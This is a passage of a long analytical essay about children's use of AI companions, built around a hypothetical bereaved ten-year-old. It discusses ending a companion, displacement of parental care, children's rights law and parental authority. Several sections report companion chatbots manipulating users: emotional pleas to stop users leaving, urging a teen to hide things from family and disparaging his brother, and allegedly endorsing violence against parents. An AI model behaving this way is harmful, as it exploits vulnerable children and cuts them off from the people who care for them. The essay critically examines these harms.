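The researchers chose the clips because the children in them were upset, so the study can't show how common such distress was or how long it lasted. The participants were also judging other people's families. About as many of them opposed requiring the service to continue as supported it. Some opponents said a bankrupt company can't run servers, while others said the dependence was unhealthy or that children have to learn about loss. Someone who opposes permanent service could still accept a better ending, and some of the parents surveyed suggested a gradual phase-out and access to a counsellor.

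Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, gave more warning. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits accusing it of endangering children, it announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited those users to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit before the cut-off. It promised to replace chat with other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters. The eSafety Commissioner confirms that under-18s have had no open-ended chat since that date. Child safety advocates praised the decision, though Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports doubts about how the company would check ages.

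Users had four weeks' notice of the ban, but *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) quotes a description of it as "absolute hell". The researchers used a language model to search more than 300,000 Reddit posts for accounts of losing a companion, then read about 800 themselves. Users who named their companion and spoke of it as a partner or friend expressed the most grief. Those who thought the loss could be undone often got stuck, moving old conversations to new services and trying to recreate the same character. People who had chosen to leave seemed more able to move on.

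That last finding may not mean that choice itself helps. People who delete a companion may have been ready to let it go, and people who have moved on have less reason to post. We also can't draw conclusions about ten-year-olds from these posts. The finding about reversible losses is more useful for Nadia, because it gives adults a reason not to tell a child that the companion might come back when nobody intends to restore it.

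### Whether it would be a second loss

No published study appears to have followed bereaved children after they lost an AI companion. Khan and Blagrove argue strongly against separating children from artificial companions as an experiment, so the evidence will have to come from cases where shutdowns, outages or parents' decisions separate them.

A sudden removal would probably hurt Nadia. She would lose a listener she had told about the drive to the sea, and if her mother died suddenly, someone she talked to every day would again be gone without warning. Other people might think her silly for minding, and Khan and Blagrove note that people who grieve for an artificial companion may hide it because they expect ridicule. Her father, the person she most needs for comfort, would have caused this loss.

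However, the companion never cooked Nadia's dinner or picked her up from school, and at ten she knows that a program is not a person. The adult Replika users expected to mourn their companion less than they would mourn a pet. For most children her age, the loss would probably be closer to a friend moving away than to another death in the family. That would still be hard for a child four months after her mother died, and a few children with nobody else to talk to might take it much harder.

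### How a guardian could end it

If Nadia's father has decided to remove the companion and is entitled to do so, he should tell her himself, before the companion does. If she first hears it from the companion, she will probably turn to the companion for comfort too. He should say that it was his decision, give his reasons and tell her which day it will happen. He shouldn't say that the companion has died or broken down, because she may find out that this isn't true.

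Nobody has tested how much notice a child needs. A week or so would probably give Nadia enough time to say goodbye and save her stories, and would avoid a month of arguments at bedtime. Character.AI's gradually decreasing time limit makes sense for breaking a habit, but a fixed end date is easier for a child to understand. Her father could let her choose the exact day and whether to have a last conversation, but he shouldn't pretend that the ending itself is her choice.

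In that last conversation, the companion should say plainly that it is a computer program, that it won't be lonely or hurt, and that their conversations are ending for good. It could encourage her to tell her father one of the stories. It must not plead with her to stay. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional pressure when users tried to leave, including messages saying that the companion existed only for the user. A bereaved child may be especially easy to persuade that someone will suffer if she leaves.

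Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed gentler endings, though they present them as prototypes and report no test with users. Their companion is a cloud, so users expect from the start that it will not last, and the ending celebrates the social skills they have practised. A clear ending is a good idea, but the celebration suits someone who has outgrown a companion better than a child whose father is taking it away. A cloud that fades from the screen might also be a poor choice for a child who has recently watched her mother die.

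The file of stories the family keeps should be in Nadia's own words. She should help decide what goes into it, because the same records may hold things she said in confidence. The file should leave out the companion's personality settings, because they would make it easier to rebuild the same character in another app. The company should then delete the account and confirm the deletion. If her father isn't sure, he could pause the talks and set a date for deciding, so Nadia isn't left waiting indefinitely.

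Most of this depends on the company, because a father can explain and comfort but can't export the stories or arrange a calm farewell if his only control is a delete button. He will also have to think about bedtime on the first night without the companion, when Nadia will be awake with nobody to talk to.

### The case for ending at once

If the companion has encouraged Nadia to hurt herself, talked to her sexually or urged her to hide things from her father, he should stop the conversations that day. Giving a week's notice would expose her to more harm, and a farewell would give the companion another chance to influence her.

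A quick ending may also be better when the danger is less obvious. Advance notice gives a child time to plead, copy the character into another app or spend every free hour with it before the deadline. Nadia's father may give in if he finds the arguments unbearable, and she would then learn that the decision was never final. Some parents know that their child copes better with a quick change than with advance notice.

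These are reasons to stop the conversations quickly, but not to erase everything at the same time. The company can block new conversations within seconds and keep the notes locked until the family has saved the stories. Her father can still sit down with her that evening, tell her what he has done and why, and ask her about the day they went looking for the sea.

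## Whether AI companions displace human care

A father who ends his daughter's nightly talks with an AI companion usually hopes she will talk to him instead. If she would, the companion is displacing human care, meaning that she is losing care or contact because an AI system has taken its place.

The same nightly talk can also add to human care, or fill a gap where there is none. Suppose Nadia's father used to sit on her bed at nine o'clock but stopped because she always seemed busy with her tablet. In that case, the companion has displaced him. If he still comes in and she talks to the companion afterwards, it adds to his care. If he shuts himself in his room at eight because he can't face the evening, it fills a gap. In all three cases, an observer would see a girl typing in bed. The cases differ in what would happen without the companion, which no one can observe.

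A death in the family makes displacement even harder to judge. Nadia and her father may well talk less than they did a year ago, but that could have started when her mother died. A companion that at first fills a gap in human care can also come to displace that care. If her father can't talk about his wife four months after her death, he may be able to after eight, but by then Nadia may have stopped coming to him.

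### How displacement could happen

The simplest way an AI companion can displace human care is by taking up time the child could spend with other people. This matters more at bedtime, when many parents and children talk, than on a long bus ride.

Displacement could also happen with only ten minutes of use a night if the child tells the companion things first. Once Nadia has told it that she misses her mother and feels a little better, she has less reason to tell her father. He doesn't find out, so he doesn't comfort her. A time limit would do little to prevent this. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a comparison of Reddit forums for parents and for teenagers, found that both groups discussed displacement at a similar rate of roughly 9%. Parents mostly meant that their child had stopped talking to them, rather than to friends. One asked why a child would bring anything to a parent who might refuse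 when a companion never will.

Human comfort may also start to seem worse than the companion's. The companion never gets tired or cries, whereas Nadia's father might do both, or change the subject. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests that constant accommodation can make the compromises of human relationships feel less worthwhile. One participant had become less interested in talking to her boyfriend. A ten-year-old's need for her father is very different, but he could also seem worse to her than a companion that is always patient.

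Finally, the companion might discourage the child from telling adults, or suggest that only it understands her. Unlike the other ways of displacing human care, this one requires the companion to say something it shouldn't, and it is the one that plaintiffs emphasise in the lawsuits against AI companies.

### What teenagers say about relying on companions

The largest study of teenagers' own accounts is *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026). The researchers collected 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities and filtered them by keyword. A language model then selected posts that seemed to be by 13- to 17-year-olds and extracted quotations, which software checked word for word against the originals. This left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. A second program grouped similar quotations into topics. Two of the researchers reviewed the topics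 together, kept 53 and sorted them into seven themes. The examples below come from individual users.

| Theme | Posts | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support that is always available | 1,553 | Could get support without waiting for permission or an appointment |
| Teenagers' vulnerability and age restrictions | 401 | Lost an app that had helped with their mental health because they were a minor |
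| Role-play, identity and memory | 664 | Felt cared for by motherly characters |
| Gendered and sexual scripts | 801 | Set up a parent figure, which kept turning the relationship sexual |
| Emotional dependence | 844 | Gave up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people |
| Guilt, stigma and trouble at school | 1,730 | Kept choosing the chatbot over preparing for exams |
| Dependence on the company | 584 | Kept paying because losing access felt unbearable |

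Several accounts match the routes described above. One user said the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, which made it harder for real people to meet their expectations. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew it wasn't real. But chatbots helped some users with human relationships. One practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to confess their feelings to a crush.

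The counts don't show how common any of this is. A post can appear under several themes. The search gave extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the instructions for extracting quotations gave priority to dependence and the replacement of human support. Teenagers who use a companion casually and still spend time with their families also have little reason to post about it. A model guessed the posters' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of its teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts. Even the correctly labelled teenagers were at least three years older than Nadia.

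### Studies that followed people over time

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 US adults who used Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

The researchers conclude that companions lower well-being mainly by displacing human contact, but their results support a weaker claim. They measured time with other people only in the second survey, so people who were already lonely may have turned to chatbots. The links are also small. Reduced contact accounts for only about a quarter of the association between intensive use and lower well-being, based on the paper's coefficients. The rest was not statistically significant, but it may not be zero. And 63% of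 the original participants never completed the second survey.

Randomised trials avoid the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a companion. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to De Freitas, the trial found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people among its 183 participants. Those in the chatbot group who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it affected their dealings with people more. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

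The trial is good evidence against a large and rapid effect on most users. It was too small and short to rule out a modest effect, or one that builds up over a year of nightly conversations. It also didn't focus on children, let alone bereaved ones, and participants assigned to chat with Replika may never tell it anything they would otherwise have told a parent.

### What the lawsuits allege

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (Barron, 2025) describes how Setzer gave up basketball and, on a family holiday, stayed in the hotel room with a chatbot while his brothers swam. The chatbot, which played a fictional princess, told him not to entertain other women's interest in him. But when he mentioned suicide to a different chatbot on the same app, it suggested talking to family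 or friends or calling a helpline, and he replied that it didn't understand.

In Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI argued that the US constitution protected its chatbots' words as speech. The judge rejected this argument and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders, agreed in principle to settle this case and several others. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*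 (2026).

In one of the other cases, a chatbot allegedly told a 17-year-old that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time.

A child who confides in an AI companion instead of a parent also gives those confidences to a company. After going bankrupt, Character.AI planned a December 2026 auction that would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (Oregon Department of Justice, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats*, 2026). In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned that the company's restrictions on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

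The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* makes the most direct allegation of displacement, that ChatGPT set out to replace Adam's relatives and other loved ones, including people he said he was close to, in order to keep him engaged. When Adam said he was close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the side Adam chose to show him, while ChatGPT had seen everything. According to the summary of the filings in *Nation's Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the chatbot also encouraged Adam to keep his thoughts from his family.

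OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. In its court answer, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also said he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly asked people for help and that they had ignored him. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of chats that need more context. Both sides could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend talking to people in one message and disparage them in another.

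Many similar suits are now pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight that state attorneys general filed on one day in October. The attorneys general cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI builds dependency. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT exploited one woman's longing to communicate with a dead loved one. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple allege Gemini, Google's chatbot, drew their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession" on a school-issued laptop. If the allegation is true, a school's involvement does not guarantee safety.

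Lawsuits are brought over the worst outcomes, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI companions isolate children. But a companion clearly shouldn't tell a child that it understands her better than her brother does, whatever the courts decide.

### Should a companion step back from a bereaved child?

Some people would conclude that a companion should step back from a child like Nadia by keeping their talks short, sending her to her father, and eventually no longer talking with her. This argument has three premises: caregivers matter most to how a bereaved child fares, companions reduce the child's contact with them, and stepping back restores that contact.

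The premise about caregivers is the best supported, mainly by the trial of the Family Bereavement Program, but it depends on a parent being able to listen, and some can't. If Nadia's father leaves the room whenever anyone mentions his wife, the premise is a strong reason to get him help, perhaps from a relative or a doctor. The trial excluded caregivers with major depression, so it provides the least evidence about a father in that state. If a child has no trusted adult at all, the premise shows how much support she is missing, but it is not a reason to take away her AI companion.

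Whether companions reduce contact with caregivers is much less certain. The studies of adults suggest a small effect or none, and the teenagers' accounts conflict. Companions probably do reduce contact for some children who would otherwise have gone to a willing parent. A child whose father won't talk has little contact to lose now, but she may stop trying to talk to him. A child with no trusted adult at home might stop looking for one elsewhere, such as a teacher or a friend's mother.

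The weakest premise is that human contact returns when the companion reduces its role. No published study appears to have tested this with bereaved children, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. OpenAI says its chatbot suggested that Adam Raine seek help over 100 times, yet he did not get the help he needed. His family says the chatbot was undermining those suggestions. Nolan reports that lawyers for families suing Character.AI also worried about how a sudden cut-off would affect dependent children, even though they were accusing the company of causing the dependence.

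Stepping back could easily go wrong in the two harder cases. The child with the silent father might knock on his door, get no answer and decide never to ask again. The child with no trusted adult might spend the evening alone, or find an app with fewer safeguards.

A good objection is that as long as the companion makes the evenings bearable, neither Nadia nor her father has much reason to attempt an awkward conversation. If she came to him in tears, he might manage better than anyone expects, as some fathers surely would. But the companion can't tell whether he is one of them, and Nadia would be the one hurt if it guessed wrong.

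It seems better for the companion to encourage contact with other people first and reduce its own part as somebody takes over. If a child's father starts sitting with her at the time she usually talks to the companion, it can suggest that she skip the talk that night. But nobody may take over, and the talks could continue for years, which would suit a company that profits from them. Someone outside the company should check how the child is doing after a few months. A counsellor could do this for a school's tutoring AI, but there may be nobody to do it for an app that the child downloaded herself.

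None of this applies to a child in immediate danger. She needs a person quickly, even if the first one she tries doesn't answer.

### Helping a child talk to people

Telling a ten-year-old to talk to her dad is not much use if she doesn't know how to begin. A companion could help Nadia choose a small way to start, such as asking her dad at breakfast whether he remembers the day they went looking for the sea. It could suggest writing a note if saying it aloud feels too hard. It could also warn her that he might cry, and explain that this wouldn't mean she had done something wrong.

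The next night, the companion could ask how it went. If her father left the table without answering, repeating the advice would be unkind, but the companion could help her think of someone else, perhaps an aunt who knew her mother well or a teacher she likes. If she can't name anyone, the companion could describe what a school counsellor does and help her write the first two lines of a message. Practice should lead to a real conversation fairly soon, because rehearsing with something endlessly patient could become a way of putting it off.

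The evidence that rehearsing with a companion helps users speak to someone is weak. Some users in the Reddit study said it had helped them, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who hadn't rehearsed. The study also proposes software around the model that would look across many conversations for signs that a companion is replacing people, then steer the user towards human help. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting companions join conversations with family or friends to help people talk to each other. Neither paper tests its proposal.

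In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI says it is training ChatGPT to guide people towards real-world support and evaluating it in long simulated conversations about mental health. Simulations can show whether a model keeps giving good advice throughout a long conversation, but not whether a real child takes that advice or how her father responds when she tries to talk to him.

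## What a child's wishes are and how much they should count

A companion that encourages Nadia to talk to her father is acting on an idea of what is good for her rather than on her requests. She asked it to carry on, keep her secrets and speak as her mother. How much each request should count depends on what kind of wish it is.

### Kinds of wish

A passing desire is something a child wants now and may not want tomorrow. If Nadia asks for her mother's voice once, late at night after a bad day at school, that may be a passing desire. A settled wish lasts, and the child would still have it after thinking it over. Nadia's wish to keep telling the stories looks settled, since she comes back to it every night.

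An expressed view is what the child tells someone, and it can be a poor guide to what she wants. "Never tell Dad anything" may mean only that she doesn't want him to hear about one conversation. She may also keep quiet about a strong wish because she thinks it would make him cry.

An interest is something that is good for a child whether or not she wants it, such as enough sleep or a father who knows how she is doing.

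Assent and consent are forms of agreement. If Nadia's father sets a date for ending the talks and she agrees, she has given her assent, but he could have gone ahead without it. Competent consent is agreement from someone who understands a decision well enough to authorise it herself. Lawyers and doctors call this ability "competence" or "capacity", and usage differs between countries, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Nadia almost certainly didn't give competent consent when she tapped "I agree" on the app's terms of service.

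### What the Convention on the Rights of the Child requires

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) treats a child's interests and her views separately. Under Article 3, courts, legislators, public authorities and welfare institutions must make the child's best interests "a primary consideration", which leaves room for other considerations. Under Article 5, states must respect parents' right and duty to guide a child in using her rights, in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". Adults should therefore direct her less as she comes to understand more. Article 12 gives a child who can form her own views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting her, and requires adults to give them "due weight in accordance with the age and maturity of the child".

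The Convention binds states, not fathers or software companies, and the United States has never ratified it. Almost every other country has, so it is still the closest thing to a shared standard.

The Committee on the Rights of the Child, the UN body that monitors the Convention, explained "due weight" in *General comment No. 12, The right of the child to be heard* (2009). Adults should presume that a child can form views, even if she doesn't understand every aspect of the matter, and the committee discourages any minimum age. Whoever decides must do more than listen to her. They must assess how well she understands the implications of the specific decision, because her age alone doesn't show this. If she can form her views "in a reasonable and independent manner", they must be a significant factor in the outcome. The decision-maker should then tell her the outcome and how her views affected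 it.

Treating a child's wishes as a significant factor does not give the child a veto. Nadia's father could give her views due weight and still remove the companion, if he first asked what she wanted and took her answer seriously. He would not be giving them due weight if he deleted it while she was at school, without asking her.

The committee also says that Articles 3 and 12 don't conflict, since Article 3 sets the goal and Article 12 the method for reaching it. This seems too optimistic. Hearing Nadia may well change her father's idea of what is good for her. But he may still believe that the talks are harming her, and then he has to choose between her wish and his judgement of her interests.

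The Committee on the Rights of the Child's *General comment No. 25 (2021) on children's rights* (2021) applies the Convention to digital services. It asks states to make children's best interests a primary consideration in how companies design and run those services, which extends the principle well beyond courts and welfare institutions. Its guidance that digital technology should not replace direct contact between children and parents favours the father, while its guidance that parents' monitoring should be proportionate and fit the child's evolving capacities favours Nadia.

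Two passages are harder to apply to companions. The committee wants online counselling services exempt from any parental consent requirement. A company might claim that exemption for a companion that comforts bereaved children, but the committee also expects health and counselling services to use trained staff under regulated oversight, which an ordinary companion lacks. The committee also asks states to ensure that nobody uses automated systems to influence children's emotions. Read literally, this would rule out a kind reply to a crying child, so it is more sensible to apply it to influence that benefits the company but harms the child.

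### Gillick competence

In 1980, the British health department told doctors that in exceptional cases they could prescribe contraception to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge. Victoria Gillick, a mother of five daughters, asked the courts to declare the guidance unlawful. She lost by three votes to two in the House of Lords in *Gillick v West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985).

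Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide on medical treatment for a child under 16 ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. He reasoned that parental rights exist to protect the child, so they last only as long as the child needs them. He thought a fixed age would be artificial because growing up is gradual, though he accepted that his test would leave some uncertainty. Lord Fraser agreed with an earlier judge's description of parental authority as a "dwindling right", which starts as control and ends as little more than advice.

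A girl who understood the medical facts might still fail the test, because she also had to weigh moral and family questions, including her relationship with her parents. Even if she understood all this, Lord Fraser required the doctor to try to persuade her to tell her parents before helping her. The doctor also had to believe that she would probably have sex anyway, that her health would probably suffer without his help, and that her best interests required it.

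A companion could copy the first step and encourage Nadia to involve her father, but it could not so easily take over the doctor's discretion. Both judges trusted doctors partly because their profession could discipline them, and Lord Scarman described it as "a learned and highly trained profession regulated by statute". No professional body can discipline a chatbot for wrongly judging a ten-year-old to be mature.

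English courts later narrowed the principle. Under a 1992 ruling, a competent child can consent to treatment, but her refusal doesn't necessarily prevent it. Yong (2025) asks how courts can consistently decide when to respect a competent child's choice.

A 2025 case made it clearer how far Gillick applies outside medicine. A London boy known as S was 13 when his parents took him to Ghana on what he thought was a family visit. They feared he was becoming involved with gangs, so they left him there and enrolled him in a boarding school. S found solicitors and asked the High Court to order his return. He lost and appealed. His lawyers argued that a court needed clear and compelling reasons to override the wishes of a Gillick-competent young person.

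In *Re S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana)* (2025), the Court of Appeal rejected that argument. It held that Gillick's legal effect is limited to consent to medical treatment. In other disputes, "Gillick competent" is only "a convenient label" for maturity. A mature child's wishes will usually carry more weight, but the court still balances them against everything else. The Transparency Project's *14 year old boy taken to Ghana appeal judgment* calls this passage controversial and points out that the court didn't need it to decide the case.

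S won his appeal on other grounds, and a new judge reheard the case that October. In the High Court's *Re S (Wardship: Removal to Ghana rehearing)* (2025), Mrs Justice Theis noted that he had wanted the same thing for 18 months, had instructed his own lawyers and had begun to understand why his parents acted as they did. She gave all of this "considerable weight" but still decided that he should stay in Ghana until he had finished his GCSEs, the exams English pupils take at 16. His parents opposed his return, and he still denied the more serious risks.

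So a child's wish can be settled, mature and well argued and still be overruled. Nadia is younger than S and would have a weaker claim in an English court, but following her wish would risk much less.

### Whether higher stakes call for more competence

If Nadia wants to tell one more story before bed, nobody needs to check that she understands the long-term effects of AI companions, but if she wants the companion to speak in her mother's voice every night, a careful adult would want to know much more about what she understands. On the "sliding-scale" view, which the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended in the 1980s, a person needs more competence to make a decision when the risks are greater. They argue that we can err by letting someone harm herself through a choice she didn't understand, or by overruling someone who did understand her choice. The first mistake becomes worse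 as the possible harm grows, so we should require more competence before accepting the choice.

The main objection to the sliding scale is that a person's abilities don't shrink because the outcome might be worse. The scale can also imply that a child is competent to accept something safe but not to refuse it, although both choices require her to understand the same facts. Critics suspect that people call a child incompetent because they disapprove of her choice. These critics would keep the standard fixed and ask for stronger evidence that she meets it when the risk is high. *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity* (Kim and Berens, 2023) defends varying the threshold with risk and notes that the debate is nearly fifty years old.

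For Nadia, both versions lead to a longer conversation when a request is riskier, but the critics' version is more honest. Her father could tell her, "I think you understand this, and I'm still saying no because it worries me," without pretending she is confused.

His choices have stakes too. If high stakes call for more care, he should take more care over permanently erasing her stories than over pausing the talks.

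### The right to an open future

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher, argued in a 1980 essay that children have a "right to an open future". A child can't exercise some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, until she grows up. Adults can violate these rights in advance by closing off the options while she is young, so they must hold the rights in trust for her. The argument limits what parents may do, but it also gives a reason to overrule a child whose wish would harm her too much as an adult.

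Another month of bedtime stories would close off few of Nadia's future options. The company could harm her more as an adult by keeping or selling what she confided at ten, because she could never take it back. Years with the companion could also narrow her future if they left her unable to confide in people, but the evidence for such an effect is thin. Feinberg's argument therefore gives her father a stronger reason to limit what the company stores than to end the conversations.

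The philosopher Claudia Mills objected in 2003 that no childhood keeps every option open. A girl who practises the violin every day has less time to become a swimmer, and a girl who tries everything may never learn what it is like to care deeply about one thing. Childhood also matters for its own sake, so if the talks comfort Nadia now, that is worth something even if she gets nothing from them as an adult. The open-future argument works best against choices that are hard to undo and helps little with others.

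### What grief does to a child's judgement

Philosophers disagree about how emotion affects competence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the role of emotion in choice among the central questions. Distress can make it harder to weigh options or to imagine feeling differently next week. But if grief alone made people incompetent, Nadia's father couldn't decide either. A request that Nadia makes in tears at midnight is a reason to ask her again on Saturday morning, but it doesn't show that she can't judge anything about the companion.

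Bereavement has also taught her things he may not know. She knows what it is like to lose a mother at ten, which stories comfort her and which hurt, and whether she sleeps better after telling them. In General Comment 12, the Committee on the Rights of the Child gives a child's experience as one reason for parents to move from directing her to advising her.

But losing her mother taught Nadia nothing about how companies make money or how a habit might affect her in two years. *Ditching decision making capacity* discusses a proposal that may help. Navin and colleagues think that a patient can sometimes have the authority to refuse a treatment because of its burdens, even if she can't compare all her options. By analogy, Nadia can judge how much it would hurt to be forbidden to talk about her mother. Her view on that deserves more weight than her view that the companion will be good for her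 until she grows up.

### The same request at five, ten and sixteen

Suppose three bereaved girls each say, "Please don't let Dad delete it." A list of abilities that the Court of Appeal quoted from an earlier case helps to compare the girls. To decide competently, a child should understand the choice and the consequences of either answer, remember the information long enough to use it, weigh it, and communicate a decision.

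The five-year-old may think the companion will die, or that her mother is somehow inside it. Most seven-year-olds can't give informed consent to much beyond what they eat or wear, according to Child Protection Resource's *How do children 'consent'?*, so she probably can't weigh up the decision. Her plea still shows something frightens her. An adult could ask her to draw what she thinks will happen, correct any mistakes and stay with her while it ends. Her wish should affect how her father ends the companion much more than whether he does.

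Nadia, at ten, probably knows that the companion is software and can explain what she would miss. She could remember a simple explanation of her father's worries and respond to it. She would find it harder to weigh tonight's comfort against a dependence that might build up over a year. English judges have been cautious about children this age. In a 1984 kidnapping case, Lord Brandon did not expect juries to find often that a child under 14 understood enough to consent to being taken away. Nadia's wish should be able to change her father's plan, for example by persuading him to try shorter talks first, but it shouldn't settle the matter.

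The sixteen-year-old can usually consent to her own medical treatment in England, so it seems reasonable to take her opinion of a chatbot seriously. If she understands what the company stores and has thought about why she uses the companion, her father should mostly advise her, and overrule her only for a serious reason, such as messages that encourage her to hurt herself.

These are typical cases, and an individual child may not fit them. A ten-year-old who helped nurse her mother for a year may understand some things better than a sheltered teenager.

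### When the companion has shaped the wish

Suppose the companion has told Nadia every night that it missed her, and she now begs her father to keep it. He might answer that of course she wants it, because the company built it to make her want it.

We listen to children's wishes partly because they are evidence of what is good for them. If a company has tuned a companion's replies to bring users back, Nadia might want to keep it whether or not it helps her, so her wish gives her father little evidence that it does. We also listen because the wishes are the child's own, and a wish that someone produced for profit seems less her own. The Convention supports this argument, since the Committee on the Rights of the Child, in General Comment 12, interprets a child's right to express her views "freely" to mean that nobody may manipulate her or put undue pressure on her. The Committee's later comment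 on digital services asks states to stop automated processes from interfering with children's ability to form opinions, because companies may have commercial reasons to influence them.

But people shape children's wishes all the time. Nadia may support a football team because her father does, and want to see her aunt on Sundays because her aunt is kind and bakes. People don't usually discount those wishes. Her father could also put undue pressure on her, perhaps by looking so hurt that she says she never liked the companion.

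This reply is right that outside influence alone is no reason to ignore a wish. What matters is whether the influence would stop if it began to harm Nadia, which the reply does not address. An aunt who noticed that Nadia was losing sleep would send her to bed, even if it cut short a lovely evening, whereas a companion designed to maximise the time she spends with it would keep talking. Her wish for a companion that ends the talk at nine and suggests telling her father a story is more like her wish to see her aunt.

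How much to discount a child's wish therefore depends on the product, and parents rarely know how a company has tuned it. The general evidence is mixed. Major platforms have used emotional pressure to keep users, but Replika proved less habit-forming than word games. The company should have to disclose what it trained the companion to maximise. Without that information, Nadia's father should look for specific evidence of pressure, such as messages pleading with her to stay. Otherwise, he could dismiss anything she says as the app's influence.

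Even a manipulated wish matters somewhat, because ignoring it still hurts the child. If the companion has made Nadia desperate to keep it, her desperation is weak evidence that she should, but it is a good reason to take the companion away gently.

### How to check a wish

The committee wrote in 2009 that good practice for assessing children's capacity still had to be developed. The checks below are proposals, and each can mislead.

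The simplest way to test a wish is to ask again on another day, at a different hour, since a wish that appears only at midnight may pass. S's wish lasted 18 months, and the judge took that seriously. But dependence can last too, so she also looked at whether he had become more thoughtful about his situation. An adult could likewise ask whether Nadia can now see why her father is worried, even if she disagrees.

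A wish should also stay the same after Nadia discusses it with someone she trusts who has no stake in the answer. Her father and the company both have a stake, so an aunt or a school counsellor would be better. If Nadia changes her mind during that conversation, she may have learned something, or she may just want to please the adult, so it is worth asking her once more a few days later.

Someone should also tell her that the company stores what she types, that it could change or shut down the companion, and that the companion won't be lonely without her. If she wanted to keep it mainly to spare its feelings, she may then change her mind. If she says that only the companion remembers the drive to the sea, her father will know that he could help with that himself.

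A few nights without the companion, perhaps at her grandmother's, might show whether the child misses the talks or only the routine, though missing the talks on the first night proves little.

Asking a child about her wishes could easily become an interrogation. The Committee on the Rights of the Child advises against interviewing a child more often than necessary and prefers a conversation to a one-sided examination. Two or three short conversations should be enough. The companion shouldn't hold them, because if it asks a ten-year-old "Do you want me to go?", she will probably type "no". If she has asked for the same thing several nights in a row, it could point that out to her and suggest that she tell someone.

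Nadia's request to carry on would probably pass most of these checks. Her request for secrecy might fail them once someone asks what she is afraid of, since there may be things she would like her father to know without having to tell him herself. Her request for her mother's voice should at least wait until daytime. When her father has decided, he should tell her which of her reasons changed his mind and which didn't.

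## What guardians' authority rests on and where it ends

Nadia's father can ask her what she wants, listen and explain his reasons, but he still makes the final decision. Most contemporary philosophers reject the idea that children are their parents' property, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights and Obligations of Parents*, so his authority needs some other basis. That basis affects how far his authority extends.

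### Four grounds for a guardian's authority

The most familiar reason for guardians' authority is that they know their children. The Conversation's *When parents disagree with doctors on a child's treatment* notes that doctors understand the illness, but parents usually know how their child will experience the treatment. Diekema (2004), in *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment*, adds that most parents care about their children, so they tend to use what they know for the child's good. Nadia's father may know that she says "fine" when she is about to cry. But if her mother handled bedtimes and school worries, he may still be learning things that an aunt has known for years. Nobody thinks this entitles the aunt to overrule him, so guardians' authority can't rest on knowledge alone.

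Guardians also bear some of the consequences of their decisions. If ending the talks goes badly, Nadia's father will be the one sitting up with her at night, and a court could hold him responsible if he neglected her. Still, Nadia bears more of the consequences than he does, and no one holds a father to account for an ordinary mistake, such as forbidding a subject his daughter needed to talk about. But he is responsible for her whole upbringing, while a company, though it can be sued, is responsible mainly for the damage its product does.

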